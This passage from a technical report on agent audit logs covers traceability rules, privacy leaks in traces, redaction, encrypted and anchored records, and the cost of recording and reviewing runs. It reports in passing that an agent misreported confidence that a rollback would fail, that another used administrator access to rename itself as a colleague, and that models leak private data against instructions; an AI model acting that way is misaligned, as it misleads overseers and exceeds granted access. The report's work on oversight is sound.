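This log might well comply with the Act. CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The utility can show both, but an agent can meet both conditions and still make a bad decision. The log doesn't show whether the agent had read an outdated map of the network, whether an engineer approved the closure, or whether the agent considered another valve.

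| Evidence | Article 12 | Singapore Consensus | FINOS Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic record of events | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| Parameters of each tool call | Not specified | Recommended | Recommended |
| Human approvals | Not specified, apart from checks of biometric matches | Not specified | Recommended |
| The agent's reasoning | Not specified | Recommended | Recommended |
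| Protection that reveals tampering | Not specified | Recommended | Recommended |
| Verification without access to the provider's systems | Not specified | Not specified | Recommended |

With a Tier 3 log, the hospital could answer far more of its questions, but the log might still not explain the decision correctly. The agent's stated reasons could omit the map that contributed to its error, since models in faithfulness tests often omit factors that influenced their answers. FINOS also asks for confidence scores where feasible, but these may be unreliable too. The Replit agent wrongly expressed high confidence that a rollback would not work.

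Actions missing from the log are a problem under all three. FINOS comes closest to addressing this by suggesting that investigators correlate an agent's decisions with events in external systems. The utility could go further and routinely compare the agent's log with the valve controller's record, because a log may be incomplete even if an assessor has found it compliant.

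## Privacy and confidentiality in detailed traces

If the utility logs enough detail to answer the hospital's questions about the closed valve, the log could also contain customers' names, addresses and medical needs. Agents read customer files, emails and source code as they work, and a full trace copies whatever they read. The operator has a second store of sensitive data to protect, and every engineer or auditor who opens the trace can see that data.

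### What a full trace exposes

Agents tend to pass on more personal data than a task requires. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios each, drawn from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The agents sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and such data appeared in the system logs even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 74% for tools and 85% for logs. The log figure was higher because the model sometimes wrote about private details that it then did not send. In over 65% of scenarios, private data reached a tool or a log while the answer to the user contained none, so a company that checked only the answers would have missed it. These models are old, and newer ones may leak less.

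Credentials often get into traces because software prints them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes 1,371 issues in 437 add-on packages for agents, and 73.5% of the issues involved console logs, debug output or responses from other services. Agent frameworks copy printed output into the model's context, so a password that a developer printed while debugging can end up in the trace. Users also paste credentials into prompts. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) gives the example of a prompt containing an API key, typically with a short instruction to continue from a failed run. Anyone who steals such a log may also gain access to the systems it describes. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports credentials in the runtime logs of 138 AI applications on public hosting sites, personal medical data in 62, and users' prompts in 5,755.

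A coding agent's trace can also expose trade secrets, because it can contain the text of every file the agent opened. Internal host names, storage locations and customers' subdomains can help an intruder, and 1,758 of the 230,935 sessions in the cybersecurity dataset contained at least one of these.

A trace also records how employees work. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collected 635,886 agent sessions from public GitHub projects without asking the developers to opt in. The logs were already public, and the team left out names and email addresses. But each session is linked to a user's account and includes the prompt, the agent's reasoning and every tool call, whether or not the work succeeded. A manager with similar logs from inside a company could see when each developer worked, what they asked for and how often the work failed.

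Even a trace without names can reveal something about the user. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models only the tool calls that agents had made for 1,000 invented users, and asked for 17 facts about each user, such as citizenship and religion. The models were right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without a trace. Linking one user's sessions across four kinds of task raised accuracy to 32.77%. The models almost never guessed names or other exact identifiers, getting 35 right out of 16,000. The leak is modest, but the operator of a tool gateway that handles all of a company's calls is in the best position to exploit it.

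### Private details repeated in the reasoning

Logging a model's reasoning creates a further privacy risk, because models copy private details into it even when told not to. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave eight reasoning models a user's profile and asked whether to share a particular detail, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. The prompt told the models to write placeholders such as "<age>" in their reasoning. Between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces contained private data anyway, and seven of the eight models used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer. In most leaks, the model simply wrote down the detail it was asked about, such as the user's age, before deciding whether to share it.

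Newer models still leak private data in their reasoning. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) put three invented people's records in a model's instructions and told it to disclose only those of the logged-in user. Across four families of reasoning models, 3% to 49% of complete replies had protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning reasoning on cut the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies then leaked in the reasoning, the answer, or both. An extra instruction to keep personal data out of the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

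Providers' summaries of a model's reasoning can still leak confidential information. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a secret password in its answers but often did in the summaries of its reasoning.

Green and colleagues also tried replacing the private details in the reasoning before the models wrote their answers. The answers became slightly more private, but the models' score for sharing the right details fell by 8.13 percentage points on average. An operator can avoid this drop by redacting only the logged copy of the reasoning. But an investigator could not use that copy to recalculate the model's activations, because that requires the exact tokens.

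### Redaction and the search for the faulty step

The obvious way to protect confidential data in a trace is to remove the values and keep the structure. Zhu and Pu tested this with a view of the trace that kept each event's identity, type, status and links to other events, but replaced all inputs, outputs, retrieved documents and error messages with a redaction mark.

| | Full trace | Values redacted |
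|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a run failed (F1 score) | 99.3% to 100% | 78.9% to 100% |
| Naming the step that introduced the fault | 33.8% to 97.2% | At most 0.5% |
| Naming the decisive step in TraceElephant's natural failures | 9.6% to 24.3% | 0% |

The ranges cover five models. With the redacted traces, the models could usually tell that something had gone wrong but almost never where it started. The test exaggerates this loss for the generated faults, because the researchers designed them so that only the content of a decision revealed the origin. But the models also failed on all the natural failures, which nobody designed that way.

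A redacted trace can still be used to find where a fault began, depending on which fields are kept. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of decisions, no model found the origin in any run. When they removed the tool inputs and outputs and several other fields, but kept the decisions, the components' identities, the source documents and the final check, the models found the origin in 86.1% to 100% of the faulty runs. An operator might therefore be able to drop bulky tool results and keep the decisions. In this benchmark, though, a decision was only a short reference to a record. A real decision might be to send a named patient's results to a named doctor, so the field most useful for finding the fault could also be the most private.

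Redaction filters that search for patterns like card numbers also miss paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient is being treated for diabetes in place of the diagnosis code. El Yagoubi and colleagues classed 82% of the leaks they analysed as paraphrases. They built a stricter filter that masked private fields in agents' messages to each other and in their memory. It reduced leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4% of scenarios, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9% because some agents needed the data.

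### Keeping the comparison without the name

An engineer often needs to know only whether two values match, not what they are. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test around this idea in *Where the Evidence Lives*. In one run, a program should have exported 64 records for customer A but instead exported 16 for customer B. An engineer has to see that the records belong to the wrong customer, but doesn't need to know who either customer is.

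The team exported each trace in several forms. One replaced names with pseudonyms that stayed the same within a run but changed between runs. Another omitted the names and added "comparison facts", such as a statement that none of the records belonged to the requested customer. For each form, a diagnostic program proposed a repair, and the team reran the work with that repair. A separate program tried to identify the requested customer from a list of 32.

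| Export | Correct output after repair (of 210 faulty runs) | Customer's details exposed (of 240 runs) | Customer singled out (of 240 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 210 | 240 | 65 |
| Redaction by pattern | 140 | 163 | 225 |
| Removal of listed fields | 140 | 226 | 221 |
| Metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison facts | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| New pseudonyms for each run | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Redaction by pattern removed the evidence for many repairs, yet it made the customer easier to single out than in the full trace. The full trace also contained other customers' details, which often left the attacker with a tie between customers. Redaction removed those details but missed the requested customer's email address where it was encoded.

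The zeros for pseudonyms and comparison facts are weaker evidence of privacy than they appear. Xu and colleagues wrote the pseudonym software for the same identifier formats that the attacker searched for, and real logs contain formats nobody has anticipated. Even with names hidden, an attacker who knew how many records each customer had identified 97 of the 240 customers from every form of export, including bare metadata. Removing seven count fields from the comparison-fact export stopped this attack without losing any repairs.

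Pseudonyms that stay the same across runs also let an attacker link traces. In the same study, an attacker could use them to perfectly separate pairs of traces about the same customer and task from other pairs. Using new pseudonyms for each run made this harder but didn't always prevent it. *TraceLab* (2026), a public release of coding-agent traces, used stable pseudonyms and dropped all messages and tool text, keeping only their length, timing and token counts. The remaining data suits research on computing load but can't be used to find out why an agent took an action, such as deleting a file.

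Comparison facts have a drawback too, because someone has to choose them in advance. In a test on 42 faulty runs, a second, independently written diagnostic program repaired all 42 with pseudonyms but only 39 with comparison facts. In two of the three failures, the export had left out a setting that the program needed.

Operators should redact a trace when they export it, not when they record it. If the recorder removes a value, nobody can recover it after an accident. They then need to store the full trace securely.

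### Limiting who can read it, and for how long

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that keeping every record does not make an agent accountable. It calls for limits on how long records are kept, who can open them and what they can be used for, and wants the parties to a dispute to receive only as much evidence as they need to settle it. Under such a scheme, an engineer might see the last week's tool calls with pseudonyms in place of names, while only an investigator with a case number could see the originals.

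These controls work only if software enforces them. Suppose a company lets its staff search the audit trail through a chatbot and instructs it not to reveal other people's data. Otroshi Shahreza tested similar instructions on Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model. The model disclosed another person's record in 26% of direct requests and in 96% of requests where the user gave a wrong value and asked for a correction. Such a chatbot should receive only the records its user is allowed to see.

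Deleting traces early is the most reliable protection, since nobody can steal or demand a trace that no longer exists. But auditors often arrive months after an event, and customers may take as long to notice a problem. A compromise is to keep the eight-field decision record for the full legal period and delete bulky tool results and reasoning sooner. The operator then has to guess which details will matter in a later dispute.

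### Three records out of a thousand

Encryption lets an operator keep a full trace but reveal only part of it. For each event, the Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues adds a small event record to the hash chain and Merkle tree. This record contains the tool's name, the time and a digest of the full content. The system encrypts the full content, or payload, and stores it separately.

Each payload has its own key. The recorder derives these keys with HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key and that nobody can run backwards:

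K_t = HKDF(master, epoch_t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event_i)

Each batch of events, or epoch, has a key K_t derived from the master secret, and each event in the batch has its own key k_{t,i} derived from K_t.

Suppose the shop's log has 1,000 events in ten batches, and an auditor needs three of them: the disk check, the retrieval of the runbook and the deletion of vol-7. The shop hands over three event keys, the three encrypted payloads, their event records and a Merkle proof for each. For each event, the auditor:

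1. decrypts the payload with its key
2. calculates the payload's digest and compares it with the one in the event record
3. uses the proof to calculate the batch's root and checks it against the anchored value

The auditor now knows that the three payloads are authentic but can't read the other 997, because an event key doesn't reveal the batch key.

Knowing which three records to ask for is difficult because an auditor who hasn't seen the payloads has to choose based on tool names and times. In Zhu and Pu's tests, models that worked from metadata nearly always picked the symptom and missed the cause. An audit would probably take several rounds, with each opened record leading to the next.

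A court could order the shop to hand over K_t, which opens all 100 events in a batch, or the master secret, which opens all 1,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme protects the other records only in a cooperative audit. Unrelated keys would not help much, because the court could order the shop to hand over all of them, as it could with any encryption scheme whose keys the shop holds.

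**Guessing from the digest.** Anyone who has the event records can, without a key, calculate the digest of a guess and compare it with the one in the log. If the only unknown part of a payload is a six-digit customer number, a laptop can try all million possibilities in about a second. The standard defence is to add a long random value, called a salt, to the payload before calculating the digest, and to encrypt the salt along with the payload. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe a salt. The plain digests of tool parameters in Sharif's draft format have the same weakness.

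Destroying the key to an encrypted payload should make the payload permanently unreadable, even in forgotten backups. In this scheme, deleting an event key doesn't do that, because the shop can derive it again from K_t. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator must destroy or re-encrypt the batch's key material. But deleting K_t isn't enough either while the master secret survives, because their formula lets anyone with that secret and the batch's identifier recalculate K_t. Destroying the master secret would work, but it would make every payload in the log unreadable.

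A better design would generate each event's key at random and store it, encrypted under the master secret, in a table that the shop can edit. Deleting a key and its backups would then make that event's payload unreadable, because the master secret could not recreate the key. The event record would stay in place, so the hash chain would still pass its checks. A million 32-byte keys occupy about 32 megabytes.

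An auditor who finds an unreadable payload has to ask whether the shop erased it to respect a customer's rights or to hide evidence. The recorder should therefore log each erasure as a separate event, with the time, the reason and the person who approved it.

### The GDPR and records that cannot change

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask an organisation to correct or erase data about them. These rules conflict with an audit trail whose value depends on it being complete and unaltered.

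The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. A utility could therefore probably refuse to erase data that the AI Act requires in its logs. But the AI Act's minimum retention period does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, so neither law fully overrides the other. The easiest way to avoid the conflict is to leave unnecessary personal data out of the logs. A record of a valve closure needs to include the valve, the pressure and the approval, but seldom the names of the households downstream.

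The most relevant official guidance on immutable records is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the final version on 7 July. According to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026), the guidelines advise against putting readable personal data on a blockchain. Organisations should keep identifying data in conventional systems and record only a cryptographic proof that the data exist, such as a keyed digest or a commitment. People's rights to access, correct and erase their data apply in full whatever the technology. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* adds that the Board does not accept technical difficulty as an excuse for non-compliance.

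The Flight Recorder follows most of this advice, since it puts no event content on the blockchain. Its unsalted digests are a weak point, because a keyed digest would stop outsiders from guessing the content. The same advice is also sensible for a company that keeps its hash chain on its own servers instead of a blockchain. Such a company can correct a false record by adding a new entry that refers to the old one.

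It is less clear whether the digest left after an erasure is still personal data. Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation take a recipient-specific approach, so the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. On that view, a salted digest might be anonymous for a stranger who reads the blockchain but personal for the shop while it still has the payload. Destroying the key and the salt would strengthen the case that the digest is anonymous for everyone. The guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer key destruction as a practical mechanism and rightly do not claim that it satisfies the GDPR.

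### Copies held by the model's provider

When an agent uses a hosted model, the provider receives the prompts and tool results that the operator is trying to protect. The consent form for *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that replays volunteers' chats with coding agents, states that OpenAI doesn't train its models on participants' data and keeps it for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Other providers and contracts may have different terms, so operators need to check their own.

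A provider's 30-day retention period causes problems for both privacy and auditing. If a customer asks for erasure, the operator can delete its own copy at once but may have to wait for the provider's copy to expire. An auditor who arrives three months later can't check the operator's log against the provider's copy, which has probably been deleted. Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider agrees not to store prompts and responses after processing them, so the operator's log may be the only record of what the model received. Companies that choose such an agreement for privacy have more reason to anchor their own logs with an outside party.

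### Proving compliance without showing the record

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The shop might want to use one to prove that its anchored log contains an approval to delete vol-7, given before the command ran, without revealing who approved it or anything else in the record.

To do this, the shop would write the check as a long series of simple arithmetic steps that calculate the record's digest, combine it with the other digests up to the root of the Merkle tree, and compare the two times. The shop would run these steps on the private record and produce a proof that it had followed them correctly. The auditor would check the proof against the anchored root without seeing the record. The comparison facts in Xu and colleagues' exports serve a similar purpose, except that the recipient has to trust whoever prepared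 the export.

The cryptocurrency Zcash has used proofs of this general kind since 2016 to show that a payment spends a valid coin without revealing which one. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such proofs for agents' audit trails to future work and don't estimate how much computation they would take. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the same check directly. A proof about one deletion in a batch of 100 has to cover the record's own digest and seven more on the way to the root, but a proof that every destructive command in a month had approval has to cover every record in the log, since any of them might be a destructive command.

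Such a proof would also be only as reliable as the log, which may omit actions or record false approvals, and it would cover only what someone had thought to check. For example, an auditor could accept a valid proof that an engineer approved the deletion of vol-7 before it ran, and never see that the tool had added "force = true".

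## What recording and review cost

Recording an agent's actions slows it down slightly and takes up storage, and operators who anchor their logs on a blockchain also pay fees. Someone also has to read the traces, which for most operators costs far more than everything else combined.

### Delay per action

The Flight Recorder adds a median delay of about 48 microseconds per event and about 30 milliseconds per batch of 100, which totals about three and a half seconds over a run of 10,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured these delays mainly on synthetic events. On their recordings of a real coding agent, the full system took about 14 microseconds more per event than plain logging.

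A gateway takes milliseconds to check each call, while the model takes seconds to choose its next action. Human approval is slower still. In the vol-7 case, the agent waited four and a half minutes for the engineer on call. An operator who wants a faster agent can therefore save more time by revising the approval rules than by changing the recorder.

### Storage

In the same tests, the average record grew from 272 bytes with plain logging to 512 with the full system. The eight fields and their encoding account for 204 of the extra 240 bytes, and the cryptography for the other 36. A million of these records would take up about half a gigabyte.

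The text that the model reads takes up much more space. Suppose a run has 50 steps and the context grows by 2,000 tokens at each one. If the recorder saves the whole context every time, it stores

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

or about 10 megabytes at four bytes per token. If it saves only what each step added, it stores 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes. The 50 event records would take up about 26 kilobytes in either case.

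An engineer can reconstruct the context at step 30 by joining the first 30 additions in order. This works only if all 30 survive and the agent's software never changed the earlier text. If the software had dropped Lemkin's eleven warnings to save space, the joined text would still contain them, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that they were in the model's context at step 30.

Changes of this kind are common. Zheng and Yang (2026) examined a month of traffic on a model service they run. In *TrajectoryDB*, they report that 80% of sessions altered earlier context, for example by summarising it or shortening tool results. They also report that 36% of a sample of 5,951 sessions split into more than one version, but they don't clearly explain how the two figures relate. Even the lower figure is too high for an operator to rely on recording only additions to the context.

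A better method is to store each block of text once, under its digest, and save a list of digests for each step. If every step in the example adds one block, the lists contain 1,275 digests and take about 41 kilobytes. The total is still under half a megabyte, and the engineer can rebuild the exact context at any step, even after the software has summarised or removed text. The operator needs a backup, because losing one block would damage every later context that included it.

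Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Footprint*, tested this method on the files saved by seven agent frameworks. It shrank them by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and the team could still restore everything it checked. By default, on the same tasks, LangGraph kept an average of 5.1 megabytes per run and OpenAI's Agents SDK kept 0.33 megabytes, although both kept enough to reconstruct the conversation exactly. An eighth framework, SmolAgents, kept nothing. In a stress test where an agent read the same 2-kilobyte status file 200 times, saving the full history at every step left 323 megabytes on disk.

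Yu and colleagues also measured a working system that prepares supply-chain quotes. The median task left 715 kilobytes of data, but one left 131 megabytes, only 2.6 megabytes of which were files the user wanted. According to its operator, the system had accumulated about 56 gigabytes over roughly 1,000 rounds of work. At that rate, a system running 10,000 rounds a day would produce 560 gigabytes a day, or about 100 terabytes over the six months for which the EU requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping that much data would cost about $2,000 a month. Storing identical blocks of data only once would probably cut the bill to a few hundred dollars.

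Storage is a more serious problem for the companies that run the models. Zheng and Yang estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre with a million fully used processors would generate 35 petabytes of text a day if it saved every input and output. About 98% of that would be input, much of it the same context sent again at each step.

### Anchoring fees

Blockchains charge for computation in units called gas. Bindschaedler and colleagues found on a test network that each anchor used about 91,800 units. They then assumed a price of 30 gwei per unit on Ethereum, where a gwei is a billionth of an ether, and $2,500 per ether:

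91,800 × 30 × 10⁻⁹ × $2,500 = $6.89 per anchor

For a secondary blockchain, which processes transactions itself and settles them on Ethereum, they assumed 0.01 gwei per unit. The costs for 100,000 events, at one event per second, are:

| Events per batch | Time covered by one batch | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
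| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The team measured gas use but not fees, so the 3,000-fold difference between the two blockchains' estimated fees comes entirely from the assumed gas prices. The estimate also seems to omit the charge that secondary blockchains usually add for posting data to Ethereum. Even if the true fee were ten times the estimate, an operator could anchor 100,000 events in batches of 100 for about $23.

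The fee depends on the number of anchors, not the number of events. An operator with 1,000 agents could combine their latest batch roots in another Merkle tree and anchor only that tree's root. This would add ten digests to each proof and divide the fee by 1,000. Operators who don't need a blockchain can avoid these fees. Bindschaedler and colleagues rate the cost of signed digests as negligible and that of timestamping services and transparency logs as low.

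### The reader's time

Language models can now review a run for less than a cent. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated reviewers on 73 failed runs, both using GPT-5-mini. AgentRx, which calls the model several times per run, cost $2.46 and took almost four and a half hours in total. The team's own system, which shortens each trace to at most 50,000 characters and calls the model once per run, cost $0.42 and took 31 minutes.

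*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of having human reviewers label the runs in two benchmarks, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. Three experts spent a combined 84.3 hours on the 184 runs in Who&When. In *TRAIL* (2025), the first reading of each run took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking took another 80 minutes.

| Reviewer | Cost per run | Working time per run |
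|---|---|---|
| One model call on a shortened trace | 0.6 cents | 25 seconds |
| Several model calls (AgentRx) | 3.4 cents | 3.7 minutes |
| Three experts (Who&When) | $9.20 | 27 minutes combined |
| One annotator and four checks (TRAIL) | $38 | About 115 minutes combined |

Many engineers earn several times $20 an hour, so the figures for human review are probably too low for a company. More thorough automated reviews also cost more than the figure in the first row. The compliance checker in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) makes about nine model calls per run. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) checks every step and uses 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per check. On the 50-step run above, it would use about 200,000 tokens, twice as many as the run added to the context.

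*Insights Generator* (2026) compared five systems that look for patterns across a whole collection of traces. Their average costs ranged from $5 to $44 per analysis. An engineer who wants to know why an agent keeps failing may learn more from one such analysis than from reading a few traces closely.

Huawei uses the single-call reviewer on an internal agent that diagnoses faults in its cloud platform. The agent completes hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps. Phan and colleagues report that the company can afford to review every run, and to review them all again after changing the agent's instructions. At 0.6 cents each, 500 reviews would cost about $3. If people reviewed the same runs and took 30 minutes on each, they would need 250 hours, or a full day's work from about 31 people.

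Most operators will therefore have models read every run and people read what the models flag. The time people spend reviewing then depends mainly on false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 5% of 500 daily runs, people spend more than 12 hours a day reading 25 runs in which nothing went wrong. Even when a model had already marked the errors, annotators in *Counsel* (2026) needed 20 to 30 minutes per run to check them.

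One human reviewer may not be enough to establish where a run went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had 22 computer science students look for the step at which long runs went wrong. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Automated diagnosis is also often wrong about the step, so an operator should budget for at least two human reviewers when the answer matters.

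### Keeping only some of the runs

Operators of busy web services usually record a sample of requests, and many agent operators now do the same. The simplest method, head sampling, is to decide at the start of a run whether to record it, typically at random. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) gives 5% as an example of a common rate.

Random samples are good for estimating averages, such as the cost of a run, but bad for finding rare events. If ten runs out of many thousands cause harm and the operator records 1% of runs, the chance of having recorded any of the ten is

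1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The operator would have to record 26% of all runs to have a 95% chance of recording at least one harmful run. Even then, the recordings wouldn't help a customer harmed in a run that wasn't recorded.

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests that operators consider sampling at 1,000 or more traces per second, and says they may want to avoid it at a few tens of small traces per second or fewer. Huawei's agent produces hundreds of traces a day, well below either rate. Agents' traces are much larger than those of web requests, but storing each block once removes most of the extra size. The same guidance warns against sampling where regulation forbids dropping data, so operators of high-risk systems shouldn't assume that they can sample the logs the law requires.

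Tail sampling waits until a run ends and then keeps it if something looks wrong, such as an error or an unusual delay. This works when failures are visible. Phan and colleagues tested rules that looked only for signs of trouble in each step's output, and these flagged 56.8% of failed runs in one dataset and 31.0% in another. In one of the failed runs, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the shop's tool could only cancel whole orders, so the agent cancelled everything. The call succeeded, so a tail sampler looking for errors would probably have discarded the run.

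It can also be hard to tell when an agent's run has ended. Zheng and Yang found that consecutive requests in the same session can be hours or days apart, and that a few sessions last for weeks. A tail sampler that waits for an hour without activity before deciding whether to keep a trace may discard the first half of a run that later goes wrong.

*The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) proposes that each machine record everything locally and send a trace to central storage only when a trigger, such as an error, shows that the trace matters. This reduces the data sent and stored centrally, but it works only if the trigger comes before newer data overwrites the trace. Until then, the only copy of the evidence is on a machine that the agent may be able to alter.

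### More detail for more dangerous actions

An operator can also record the dangerous actions in full and the rest briefly. FINOS's four tiers set the level of detail for a whole application, but the same agent may read a harmless file and delete a volume within a minute. Grading individual actions by how much harm they could do, and how hard they would be to undo, might look like this:

| Action | Example | How long to keep the full context | Review |
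|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Retrieving a runbook | 30 days | A model reads the run |
| Easy to undo | Restarting a service | Six months | A model reads the run and a person reads a sample |
| Dangerous or hard to undo | Deleting a volume, closing a water valve | Until legal claims expire | A person reads the run |

Every level should use the same eight-field record. Leaving fields out would save a few hundred bytes per action, which isn't worth the risk of the undecidable rules that Nian and colleagues describe. The operator should put command-line scripts in the top level unless it can rule out dangerous effects.

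The main objection to grading is that the step that causes the harm often looks routine when it happens. The agent's mistake with vol-7 began when it retrieved an outdated runbook, a step that belongs in the lowest level. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through, which would be step 9 of a 50-step run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs. The labels came from a language model, with high confidence in only 38 cases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

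Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Renaming an account is easy to undo and would rank low on most scales of danger, but an engineer without the details of that step would struggle to explain the run.

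The objection is a convincing reason not to decide in advance what to capture, but it is much weaker against deciding later what to keep. The recorder can save the full context of every step for 30 days after the run's last activity. If the agent takes a dangerous action in that time, the recorder keeps the whole run, including the harmless-looking steps before that action, for the longest retention period. If each block is stored once, the 30-day store would need less than 7 gigabytes for 500 runs a day like the 50-step example. The operator would have to protect that store as carefully as any other collection of full traces.

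This design still fails when nobody recognises the harm in time. The garden hose customer might not notice for six weeks that the rest of the order had been cancelled too. If the operator had classed cancellations as unimportant, by then it would have only the eight-field record, which would show the cancellation but not the conversation in which the customer asked to cancel one item.
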